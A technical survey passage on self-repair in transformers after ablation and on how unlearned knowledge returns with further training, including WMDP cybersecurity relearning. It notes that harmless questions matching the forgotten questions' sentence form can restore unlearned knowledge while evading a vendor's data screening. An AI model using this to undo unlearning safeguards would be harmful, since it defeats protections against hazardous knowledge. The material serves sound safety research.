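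Some of this repair came from what Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons. Each neuron in an MLP writes along its own direction in the residual stream, and an erasure neuron lowers a logit that an earlier component raised. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$.

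A few neurons could have a large effect. In Llama-7B, the last MLP has 11,008 neurons, and the most responsive one offset 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens with the most self-repair for one head in Pythia-160M, and found that no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of them.

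### Repair by rescaling

Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of models that compute attention and the MLP in parallel. No head or MLP comes after these heads, so only the final normalisation could respond. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Heads often write in roughly the direction the stream already points, so ablating one tends to shorten the stream. The new divisor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, which enlarges everything that remains.

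If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 15, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

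Rescaling changes the model's predictions, but this effect is not specific to the lost ability, because rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. Suppose the runner-up in the example has a logit of 5, to which the head contributes nothing. Rescaling raises that logit to 5.10. The correct token's lead falls from 10 to 9.69, whereas without rescaling it would fall to 9.5. Rescaling therefore makes the model slightly more confident in whichever answer the remaining components favour, even if that answer is wrong.

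Rushing and Nanda checked how often the divisor shrinks when they replace the output of one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. For another head, which had only the normalisation after it, setting a helpful output to zero could raise the correct token's logit.

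Across many layers and models, rescaling offsets an estimated 30%, very roughly, of a head's direct effect. This estimate includes only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and it counts shares below 0% as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. Without these adjustments, the averages were too extreme to interpret.

### Counterweights that exist before the ablation

Erasure neurons suggest that later components may not start doing something new after an ablation. They may already have been offsetting the ablated component, so the ablation only removes what they were offsetting. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these explanations, because it only compares the network with and without the component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) instead varied the component's signal by degrees.

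Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. The model had to answer "true" or "false", and its score was the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. They call these neurons the core.

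Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its natural value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

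Every standard ablation corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing 3 with the midpoint, 2, gives a dose of 0. Replacing 3 with 0 gives a dose of −2, which goes past the value for the false statement and so injects a wrong signal instead of removing the right one. Replacing 3 with the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near 1 if that statement is true and near −1 if it is false, so about half of these replacements change almost nothing.

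Even replacing the activation with its average, which is neutral over a balanced set of statements, gave doses as large as 5.1 for individual pairs. This could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

At each dose they measured the contributions of 81 later components, mostly single neurons. They replaced a component's activation with the one it would have had on the partner statement, and recorded how far the score fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one works against it. They propose that, for each component,

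$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}$ is its contribution when the core carries no signal and $\gamma$ is a fixed number that describes its dependence on the core. A component with a negative $\gamma$, which they call a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. One with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay and contributes less.

Two neurons from their Mistral results show what the equation means. The neuron in layer 31 has $\text{own} = -0.393$ and $\gamma = -0.398$, and the one in layer 24 has $\text{own} = 0.095$ and $\gamma = -0.093$. The fitted lines give these contributions, in logits:

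| Dose | State of the core's signal | Layer 31 neuron | Layer 24 neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | Halved | −0.59 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Absent | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| −1 | Reversed | 0.01 | 0.19 |

At a dose of 0, the layer 31 neuron still works against the right verdict, but half as strongly as in the intact model. Its contribution has therefore risen by 0.40, and a researcher who compared only these two conditions might conclude that it had taken over part of the core's job.

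The layer 24 neuron is also a counterweight by this definition, but it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict more and more as the signal disappears, much like a backup name mover. So although most of the strongest counterweights opposed the answer in the intact model, a negative $\gamma$ shows only that a component's response to the loss was already built in.

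### How well the dose law holds

Of the 81 components, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The data did not show whether the other 13 components depend on the core. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output directions correspond to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components.

They fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9% of each component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. If a component switched on at some threshold, its contribution would have stayed flat up to that point and then jumped.

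However, the new doses lay between the old ones, and linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the new responses better than the law did. The test therefore supports a smooth response, but not an exactly linear one. Beyond a dose of −1, where the core's activation leaves its natural range, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

The weights provide some independent evidence that the coupling is part of the trained network and not a product of the ablation. A neuron responds to the core more strongly if its input weights point along the direction in which the core writes. Ahmad and colleagues computed this alignment from the stored weights, without running the models. It ranked the components in roughly the same order as the measured sizes of $\gamma$, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the alignment does not show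 the sign of $\gamma$, and it correlates about equally well with a component's contribution in the intact model.

In control terms, $\gamma$ is a fixed gain. The controller that offset most of a stuck actuator's effect without an adaptive law also used fixed gains.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, varying the signal from two of the three name movers. The change could reach ten of the heads that earlier researchers had described, all in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One negative name mover had a $\gamma$ of −0.886, while the backup name movers that followed the law had values between about −0.02 and −0.13. By this measure, the largest response came from a head that stopped suppressing the name, and the backup heads responded less.

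This evidence comes mainly from one task with a single-token answer, plus a small test on another task. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components might have no coupling to the core in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Their results make that unlikely for the components they measured but do not rule it out elsewhere.

### Why the two estimates of rescaling differ

According to Ahmad and colleagues, rescaling by the final normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in one later component's contribution. The earlier estimate of around 30% can also be right, because it measures a different quantity, the share of a head's lost direct effect on the final logit that rescaling restores.

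The effect of rescaling is proportional to the size of the quantity being rescaled. An enlargement of 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but changes the layer 31 neuron's contribution of −0.79 by only −0.016. That change would make the neuron's opposition slightly stronger, whereas the measured opposition became weaker. A positive scaling factor also cannot turn opposition into support, yet several of the components changed sign at sufficiently large doses.

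The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's normal output, which tends to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues substituted an opposite signal, and at their largest doses they injected more of it than the neurons naturally produce, which can lengthen the stream. On true statements at the largest dose, the normalisation shrank contributions by 7% in Gemma and 11% in Qwen. The 4.5% also comes from that dose; at a dose of −1, the largest share was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues warn that their bound does not apply to deletion, so anyone who ablates components still needs to check how much the normalisation changes.

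### How much each mechanism restores

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, published in November 2026, measured the different kinds of repair together. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and ablated retrieval heads, which fetch the right name from earlier in the sentence. Let $D$ be the direct effect that the ablation removes and $H$ the resulting fall in the logit difference. Then

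$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in how much copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. The equation holds by definition, so the three terms account for all of the repair.

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, $B$ was at least twice as large as $R$. The suppression heads subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they can contribute at most that much to the repair unless they start to support the answer.

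Release of suppression therefore explains about a third of the repair in the ten-head case. Backups may not account for all of the rest, because $B$ also includes any other component that reduces its opposition.

To test what triggers the backup heads, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads' input but left it available to every other component. The backup heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas a full ablation had raised them. The backup heads evidently respond to changes that reach them through other components, and not simply to the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads, so a complete account of self-repair would have to include those intermediate steps.

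A network can compensate when a component is degraded, not only when it is removed. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues degraded ten retrieval heads by storing their main weights as 4-bit integers and deliberately rounding them poorly. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. The Pythia models are easy to compare because they learned from the same data in the same order. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. One reason is that suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to release.

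In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues fixed the outputs of selected heads at the answer position to their values from the run without ablation, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. The table gives results for three of the six models, in logits. A negative fall means the logit difference rose.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall with all heads free | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
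|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The last row shows why a small net response can mislead. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct contributions of the remaining heads rose by a net 0.07 logits, yet preventing the selected heads from responding increased the drop by another 0.30. Some of the selected heads' influence must pass through later components, and changes in other heads may partly cancel their contribution to the net figure. With both groups held fixed, the drop in the three largest models exceeded the direct effect of the ablated heads.

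The decline with size also appeared in the OPT models, a separate family. But all of these results are for retrieving names in models far smaller than today's largest. They are too narrow to show that self-repair disappears with scale, though they give no reason to assume it grows.

### Why training produces self-repair

Language models never lose a head in ordinary use, so it is odd that training prepares them for the loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because their Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without any form of dropout.

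They conjectured that gradient descent might occasionally break a component by accident, so that networks with backups would lose less during training. They called this "natural dropout". None of these experiments tested the idea, which would require changing how often components break during training and comparing the resulting models. The hypothesis would also need to explain why repair declined with size among Pythia models trained on the same data.

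A second possible explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer reduces the error that earlier layers have left in the prediction carried by the residual stream. When an early head completes a task, as it normally does, later heads that could do it have nothing to add. If someone ablates the early head, the residual stream still indicates that the task is unfinished, so a later head completes it.

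Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for iterative inference. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the original name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. They also found heads that contributed less when the heads' own output was added to their input, as if that output marked the task as complete. But self-repair did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token. Some tasks also need several heads working in sequence, and later layers are unlikely to repeat the whole sequence. Iterative inference may therefore explain repair in only some circuits.

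Standing counterweights explain the response to an ablation, but not why a network would raise a logit and then lower it again. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the prediction, which limits the loss when the model is wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, but in the two largest it was highest at the output.

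Gupta and colleagues also examined four of the models at several points in training. Suppression was generally stronger when this overshoot was larger. Suppression heads may therefore develop to correct the overshoot, with self-repair as a side effect. The evidence is only a correlation, because they did not intervene in training to change the overshoot.

Iterative inference and standing counterweights are compatible. A later component that corrects the draft in proportion to its error will have a negative $\gamma$ even before any ablation. The dose experiments count against the idea of backup components that stay idle until something fails, at least for the components tested, but they do not show why training produced the couplings. The four models showed the same responses before instruction tuning, so pretraining must have created them. The evidence favours the view that self-repair is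 a by-product of how networks refine their predictions rather than a special protection against damage, though only experiments that alter training could confirm this.

### Using an ablation as a safeguard

A developer who wants to disable a behaviour has to measure the total effect of an ablation. Direct effects can be badly misleading. For example, removing all three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an important component as irrelevant, because self-repair can hide the loss when components are ablated one at a time.

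Even a large fall in a logit may leave the answer unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues ablated many retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the loss of their direct effects alone would have given the wrong name the higher logit, but on average the right name still had the higher one. Safety depends on whether the model still produces the unwanted output, including on the prompts where repair is strongest, and an average over prompts can hide those cases.

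Ablation can also fail to remove a behaviour completely in larger models. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ablated a direction in Llama 3.3 70B associated with one of the model's ways of responding to prompts. The model then responded that way less than half as often, while ablating a random direction of equal size changed nothing. The experiment did not measure self-repair, so the remaining behaviour might come from later components that compensated or from other directions that already contributed to it.

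The developer could also disable the components that compensate. In the experiments that held heads at their intact outputs, the loss in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.58 to 1.02 logits, which shows that this can work. But finding all of these components is difficult. Most of the positive response came from one head in the one-billion-parameter model but was spread over 34 heads in the largest model, and the most active erasure neurons change from prompt to prompt. Each further ablation may also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep.

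Even a detailed map of a circuit can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues described 26 heads that reproduced 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. But when they removed certain sets of heads from both the mapped circuit and the full model, the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, so the full model was using components that the map left out.

Self-repair doesn't improve with repeated use, because the weights stay fixed. Developers can therefore capture its effect in tests before release, provided that the tests cover the kinds of prompt the model will receive and use the same ablation that will be in place afterwards. The tests must also let the model generate whole answers, because recovery from steering can take place over many tokens. They don't measure the effects of retraining after pruning (the permanent deletion of components).

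No experiment described here measured self-repair of a dangerous capability. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights could also explain why models partially recover after their refusal direction is ablated, or why unlearned material is easy to relearn, but they have no evidence for either. Explaining a laboratory procedure takes hundreds of tokens and draws on many facts, whereas completing a sentence with a name takes one token. Self-repair could be weaker in the longer task because more components would have to compensate at once, or stronger because the network has more ways to reach an adequate answer.

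## How unlearned knowledge returns with further training

Relearning changes the weights, so its effects last, unlike those of self-repair. It also often restores more than the training data contain. For example, training on 60 samples restored most of Zephyr-7B's biology score. Researchers noticed the same kind of effect in the 1980s in tiny networks, which are simple enough to show what causes it.

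### Spillover in small networks

Retraining a network on some of what it has forgotten can also restore the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described this effect in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut measured and analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs to associate 100 random strings of ten binary digits with 100 others, which took 1,300 passes through the list. They then taught it five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much, although the pairs were unrelated. The same happened when they retrained it on only 10.

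A short calculation explains this for a single output that adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose the output was right for every input until random noise changed the weights by a vector $g$, whose entries have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. On input $a$ the output is now wrong by $g \cdot a$, and one small step of gradient descent changes the weights by $-\epsilon\,(g \cdot a)\,a$. For another input $b$, that step lowers the loss $\tfrac12 (g \cdot b)^2$ by

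$$\epsilon\,(g \cdot a)(g \cdot b)(a \cdot b), \qquad \text{on average } \epsilon\,\sigma^2 (a \cdot b)^2.$$

The average is never negative. If $a$ and $b$ overlap, the noise tends to push both outputs the same way, so correcting one also corrects the other.

Training on $b$ itself would have lowered its loss by $\epsilon\sigma^2 |b|^4$ on average. When two inputs have equal length, training on one gives the other a fraction of this benefit equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Random strings of zeros and ones have a cosine of about one half, so the fraction is about a quarter. If a step on a pair gives that pair one unit of benefit, retraining 50 pairs gives an untrained pair $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ units and a retrained pair $1 + 49 \times 0.25 = 13.25$, a ratio of 0.94. With 10 retrained pairs, the ratio is 0.77.

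These strings overlap because none of their entries is negative. If the entries can be −1 as well as 1, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, and Hinton and Plaut show that the benefit one pair gives another shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. This spillover therefore depends on what the inputs have in common, and it also fades as retraining continues.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) shows that in a linear network with $n$ weights and inputs that point in random directions, fully relearning $m$ associations removes on average a fraction $m/n$ of the error that random noise caused on the other associations. Relearning 90 associations therefore removes an average of 90% of that error if the network has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000.

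If this formula held literally, training on 60 samples would restore almost nothing in a model with seven billion weights, even if every token counted as a separate association. So either unlearning differs from random damage or texts overlap far more than random inputs do, and probably both are true.

Some kinds of damage can reverse the effect. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), where the weights of a linear network all shrink towards zero by the same factor, relearning some associations makes the network worse at the others on average.

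Even unrelated training can restore a little lost knowledge. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) taught 100 pairs to a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's, damaged what it had learned, and then trained it on five pairs it had never seen. When the damage came from learning other pairs, performance on the original 100 improved after one pass in 63.4% of 380 runs, but by the sixth pass it was above its post-damage level in fewer than half the runs. When the damage was random noise, performance improved after one pass in 65.3% of runs and was still above its post-damage level in most runs after 50 passes.

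Their explanation is geometric. Let $A$ be the weights that solve the old task and $C$ the weights that solve the new one, at a distance $d$ from $A$. Damage moves the network a distance $r$ from $A$ in a random direction $u$. Training that heads straight for $C$ first brings the weights closer to $A$ whenever

$$u \cdot (C - A) < r.$$

In a space of $n$ dimensions, the left side is typically about $d/\sqrt{n}$. With about 2,000 weights and $d = 10r$, that is roughly $0.2r$, so almost any new task should help at first. The observed figures were much lower because real training does not follow a straight line. Harvey and Stone counted only how many runs improved, not by how much, so their result shows that unrelated training can revive a memory but gives little indication of how strongly.

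### Where pruned concepts reappear

In these networks, the knowledge faded through noise or new learning. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deliberately deleted knowledge from three small language models. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to label the names of people, places and organisations. Then they ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

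The F1 score of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Further training on the same task raised the score to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight.

The concept came back in different neurons. DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names before pruning and 9% afterwards, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the concept similarly shifted from the last layer to the one before it, and in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly through the layers. Monitoring only the neurons that originally carried the concept would have missed its return.

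Neurons that came to represent the concept had often represented something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose and varies widely among neurons.

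Retraining took two epochs, only one fewer than the model had originally needed to learn the task. Those two epochs covered about 30,000 sentences, far more than 60 samples. The sentences contained labelled place names, so the loss measured the missing ability directly. The experiment shows that a network can rebuild a concept in spare neurons when training requires it, but it is weak evidence that the concept had survived the pruning.

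The evidence from DistilGPT2 is even weaker. Removing its place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The place-name neurons were evidently not the ones the model depended on most for the task.

### Harmless data that restore a forgotten text

In benign relearning, a model regains unlearned knowledge after training on data that contain no examples of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, which did not include the passage. The model then produced the passage again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that training on questions from other fields, such as chemistry, could undo the unlearning of business questions.

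Hu's group later built a benchmark, BLUR, that sorts retraining data by how closely its topic matches the forgotten material. Closer topics seemed to restore more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran the tests and found the comparison flawed because the datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger one gave the model more training steps. When they trained for the same number of steps on every dataset and used the best score from any step, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

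Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors, by making a Llama model with seven billion parameters forget ten of them. The test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. They then compared two sets of retraining data:

- The topical set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
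- The set with matching form asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

To measure the similarity of two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$, they counted the fewest single-character edits $d$ that turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

"Cat" and "cart", for example, differ by one insertion and score $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The set with matching form averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test material, compared with 0.23 for the topical set.

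The training set with the matching form restored more of the unlearned knowledge than the topical set under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the matching set brought the names back within a few steps, while the topical set never did. The topical set contained the forgotten names, but it gave them in the questions and asked for the birthplace, so the model got little practice in producing a name from a birthplace.

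To find out why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into template tokens, such as "The full name of the author is", and keyword tokens, which give the name. During unlearning, the loss rose much more on the template tokens than on the names. Gradient ascent had mostly trained the model not to begin the answer, and training on any set of name questions could reverse this. On the unlearned model, the gradient from the set with matching form was also much closer in direction to the gradient from the forgotten questions.

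They then reduced the similarity itself, from 0.45 to 0.22, by having GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The losses on template and keyword tokens now rose about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps the matching set no longer restored the names. This intervention is better evidence than the BLUR comparison, where the average similarities differ by only a few hundredths between topics.

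A company that sells fine-tuning can screen customers' data for a forbidden topic, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless questions that share only their sentence form with the forgotten ones are much harder to detect or justify rejecting.

### Which training data carry an error signal

In fine-tuning, the error signal comes from the training data. As in the update rule for a transformer's final matrix, the gradient for a weight $W_{ij}$ in any layer is an error multiplied by an input:

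$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation coming in on channel $j$ and $\delta_i$ is the error passed back from the output. If either factor is zero, plain gradient descent leaves the weight alone. So harmless text can directly undo a change made by unlearning only if it activates the altered weights and the model also makes errors on it that those weights affect.

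In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report results that show the effect of both factors. They made Llama models with one and three billion parameters forget authors from TOFU, then retrained each model for one epoch on the other authors, on the forgotten ones, or on both. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 if the model completes a forgotten answer from the question alone and falls towards 0 as the model needs to be given more of the answer first. The table covers models that had forgotten 20 authors. "Retained performance" is a combined score on material the model should have kept, measured before retraining.

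| Model and method | Retained performance | Before retraining | Other authors | Forgotten authors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.392 | 0.104 | 0.486 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.285 | 0.164 | 0.396 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| 1B, never learned them | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| 3B, gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.098 | 0.581 |
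| 3B, NPO | 0.674 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 0.396 |
| 3B, RMU | 0.667 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
| 3B, never learned them | 0.651 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Gradient ascent severely damaged the models' performance on the authors they were meant to retain. Training on those authors therefore produced large errors, and correcting them also restored much of what the models were meant to forget. In the 3B model, NPO and RMU left the retained material intact, so the same training had little to correct and extraction strength hardly changed.

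The same contrast appears within a single method. When gradient ascent was used to remove only two authors from the 1B model, retained performance stayed at 0.594, and retraining on the other authors did not restore knowledge of those two (0.187 before, 0.185 after). Limiting collateral damage may therefore also reduce the error signal from harmless data. However, removing more authors also changes the weights more, which confounds the comparison.

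RMU in the 1B model fits the pattern less well. Its retained performance was close to normal, yet training on other authors raised extraction strength from 0.056 to 0.291. Small errors can evidently be enough to bring knowledge back if they act on the right weights.

Results for hazardous knowledge are mixed too. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, and retraining on the retain set alone raised it to 42.4%. An untreated model scored 43.0% after the same retraining. Harmless data failed to revive knowledge in the 3B Llama after RMU, but a developer can't assume the same will be true of another model treated with RMU.

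Adding the forgotten authors to the training data made a far larger difference. The 3B model treated with RMU went from 0.034 to 0.810 when it trained on both groups, although this added only 400 questions to the other 3,600. The model that had never learned those authors reached 0.075 with the same data, so one epoch was not enough to teach them from scratch.

Training on the forgotten authors alone restored much less, although that data carries the most direct signal. One epoch on those 400 questions contains about a tenth as many training steps as one epoch on 4,000, so the "forgotten authors" column is a poor guide to how much signal the questions contain. Yoon and colleagues found the same imbalance in BLUR.

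### A shared inhibitor

The error signal shows which data can start a recovery. Completing it may take so little training because unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that detects a certain context and blocks the answer.

Suppose a model's knowledge puts the right name 5 logits ahead of the alternatives, and unlearning adds a component that subtracts 6 from that lead whenever a question asks for an author's full name. The right name now trails by 1 for every forgotten author. If the component also responds to name questions about other authors, training on those questions will weaken it. Once it subtracts only 2, all the forgotten names lead by 3, though none appeared in the new training data. Questions about birthplaces would not activate the component, so training on them would not change it. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern.

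*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), by Timothy Qian and colleagues, tests the idea by trying to build several inhibitors instead of one. The method divides the forget set into $k$ parts. At stage $i$, it unlearns the first $i$ parts while training the model to keep the remaining $k - i$. With three parts, the first stage has to block part 1 without blocking parts 2 and 3, so it cannot rely on what all three share. The next stage has to block part 2 without blocking part 3.

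If unlearning normally creates one shared inhibitor, retraining on one part of the unlearned knowledge should restore less of the rest after layered training. Qian and colleagues found this in small artificial tasks and in language models, with several underlying unlearning methods. The result supports the explanation only indirectly, because layered training might have made the model harder to restore in some other way. Settling the question would require finding the inhibitor and switching it off without retraining.

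### Dormant weights close to the original

A related explanation is based on how far unlearning moves the weights as a whole. If it moves them only slightly, the original solution remains nearby, and almost any further training may lead back to it.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether image classifiers recover unlearned knowledge with further training. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Training on only the retained images brought it back to nearly 100%, whereas a model that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at 50% under the same training. Models were more resistant to this recovery when their weights had moved further from the original. They were also more resistant when the loss rose along the straight line between the old and new weights, which suggests that a barrier separates the two solutions. The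 researchers then used weight distance as a goal during unlearning to make models more resistant to later training.

Distance alone is a poor measure, however, because it doesn't show which weights moved. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, moving them about as far as their own unlearning method did. The model still answered 56.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original, and further training on harmless data did not raise its accuracy. It had forgotten almost nothing, so its accuracy had little room to recover, yet it would look robust if judged by distance or lack of recovery.

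The barrier predicted relearning no better on TOFU. In 42 of the models Chen and colleagues tested, the loss did not rise between the original and the unlearned weights, yet those models differed greatly in how easily they relearned. The finding about image classifiers may be correct but not apply to language models.

The inhibitor and the dormant weights are both in the network that went through unlearning. Distillation trains a new network to imitate that network's outputs, so the new network would contain neither.

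### Weak traces in the representation

Knowledge could also survive in parts of the representation that unlearning barely changed. A model's activations for a topic vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. An unlearning loss that sums squared differences gives most of its weight to the strong directions.

A piece of knowledge might shift the activations by 10 units along one direction and by 1 unit along another. An update that erases only the larger shift removes 99% of the total squared size (100 of 101). The smaller shift that remains may be too weak to affect the answer, but later training can amplify it, which should take fewer steps than learning the knowledge from scratch.

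This would explain how RMU could keep linear probes from finding the knowledge and still be undone within 30 training steps. A probe trained on limited data can miss a weak signal that gradient descent can strengthen. TOFU may be a similar case, since unlearning reduced the template tokens, a large and repeated part of each answer, more than the few tokens that mattered.

These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it, because an inhibitor could also produce them. A direct test would be to erase the minor components too and measure the relearning budget again. If recovery took about as long as before, the weak traces would not have been the cause.

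### The alignment gap

Chen and colleagues start from the two-factor gradient, in which a weight's update is proportional to its input times the error signal it receives. If a weight receives input on the forget set but not on the retained data, training on the retained data cannot change it, so an edit to that weight should last. They therefore ask whether unlearning changed weights that matter mostly for the forget set.

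For each weight they compare how strongly its input channel responds to the two kinds of text. If $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the sizes of the activations on forget and retain data, the weight's importance for each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared change in each weight, the forget-retain alignment gap is

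$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has activations of 3 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second has the reverse, so $F = (3, \tfrac13)$ and $R = (\tfrac13, 3)$. If unlearning changes only the first weight, the cosines are 0.99 and 0.11 and the gap is 0.88. If it changes both equally, the cosines match and the gap is zero. Moving both weights ten times as far would increase the distance tenfold but leave the gap at zero.

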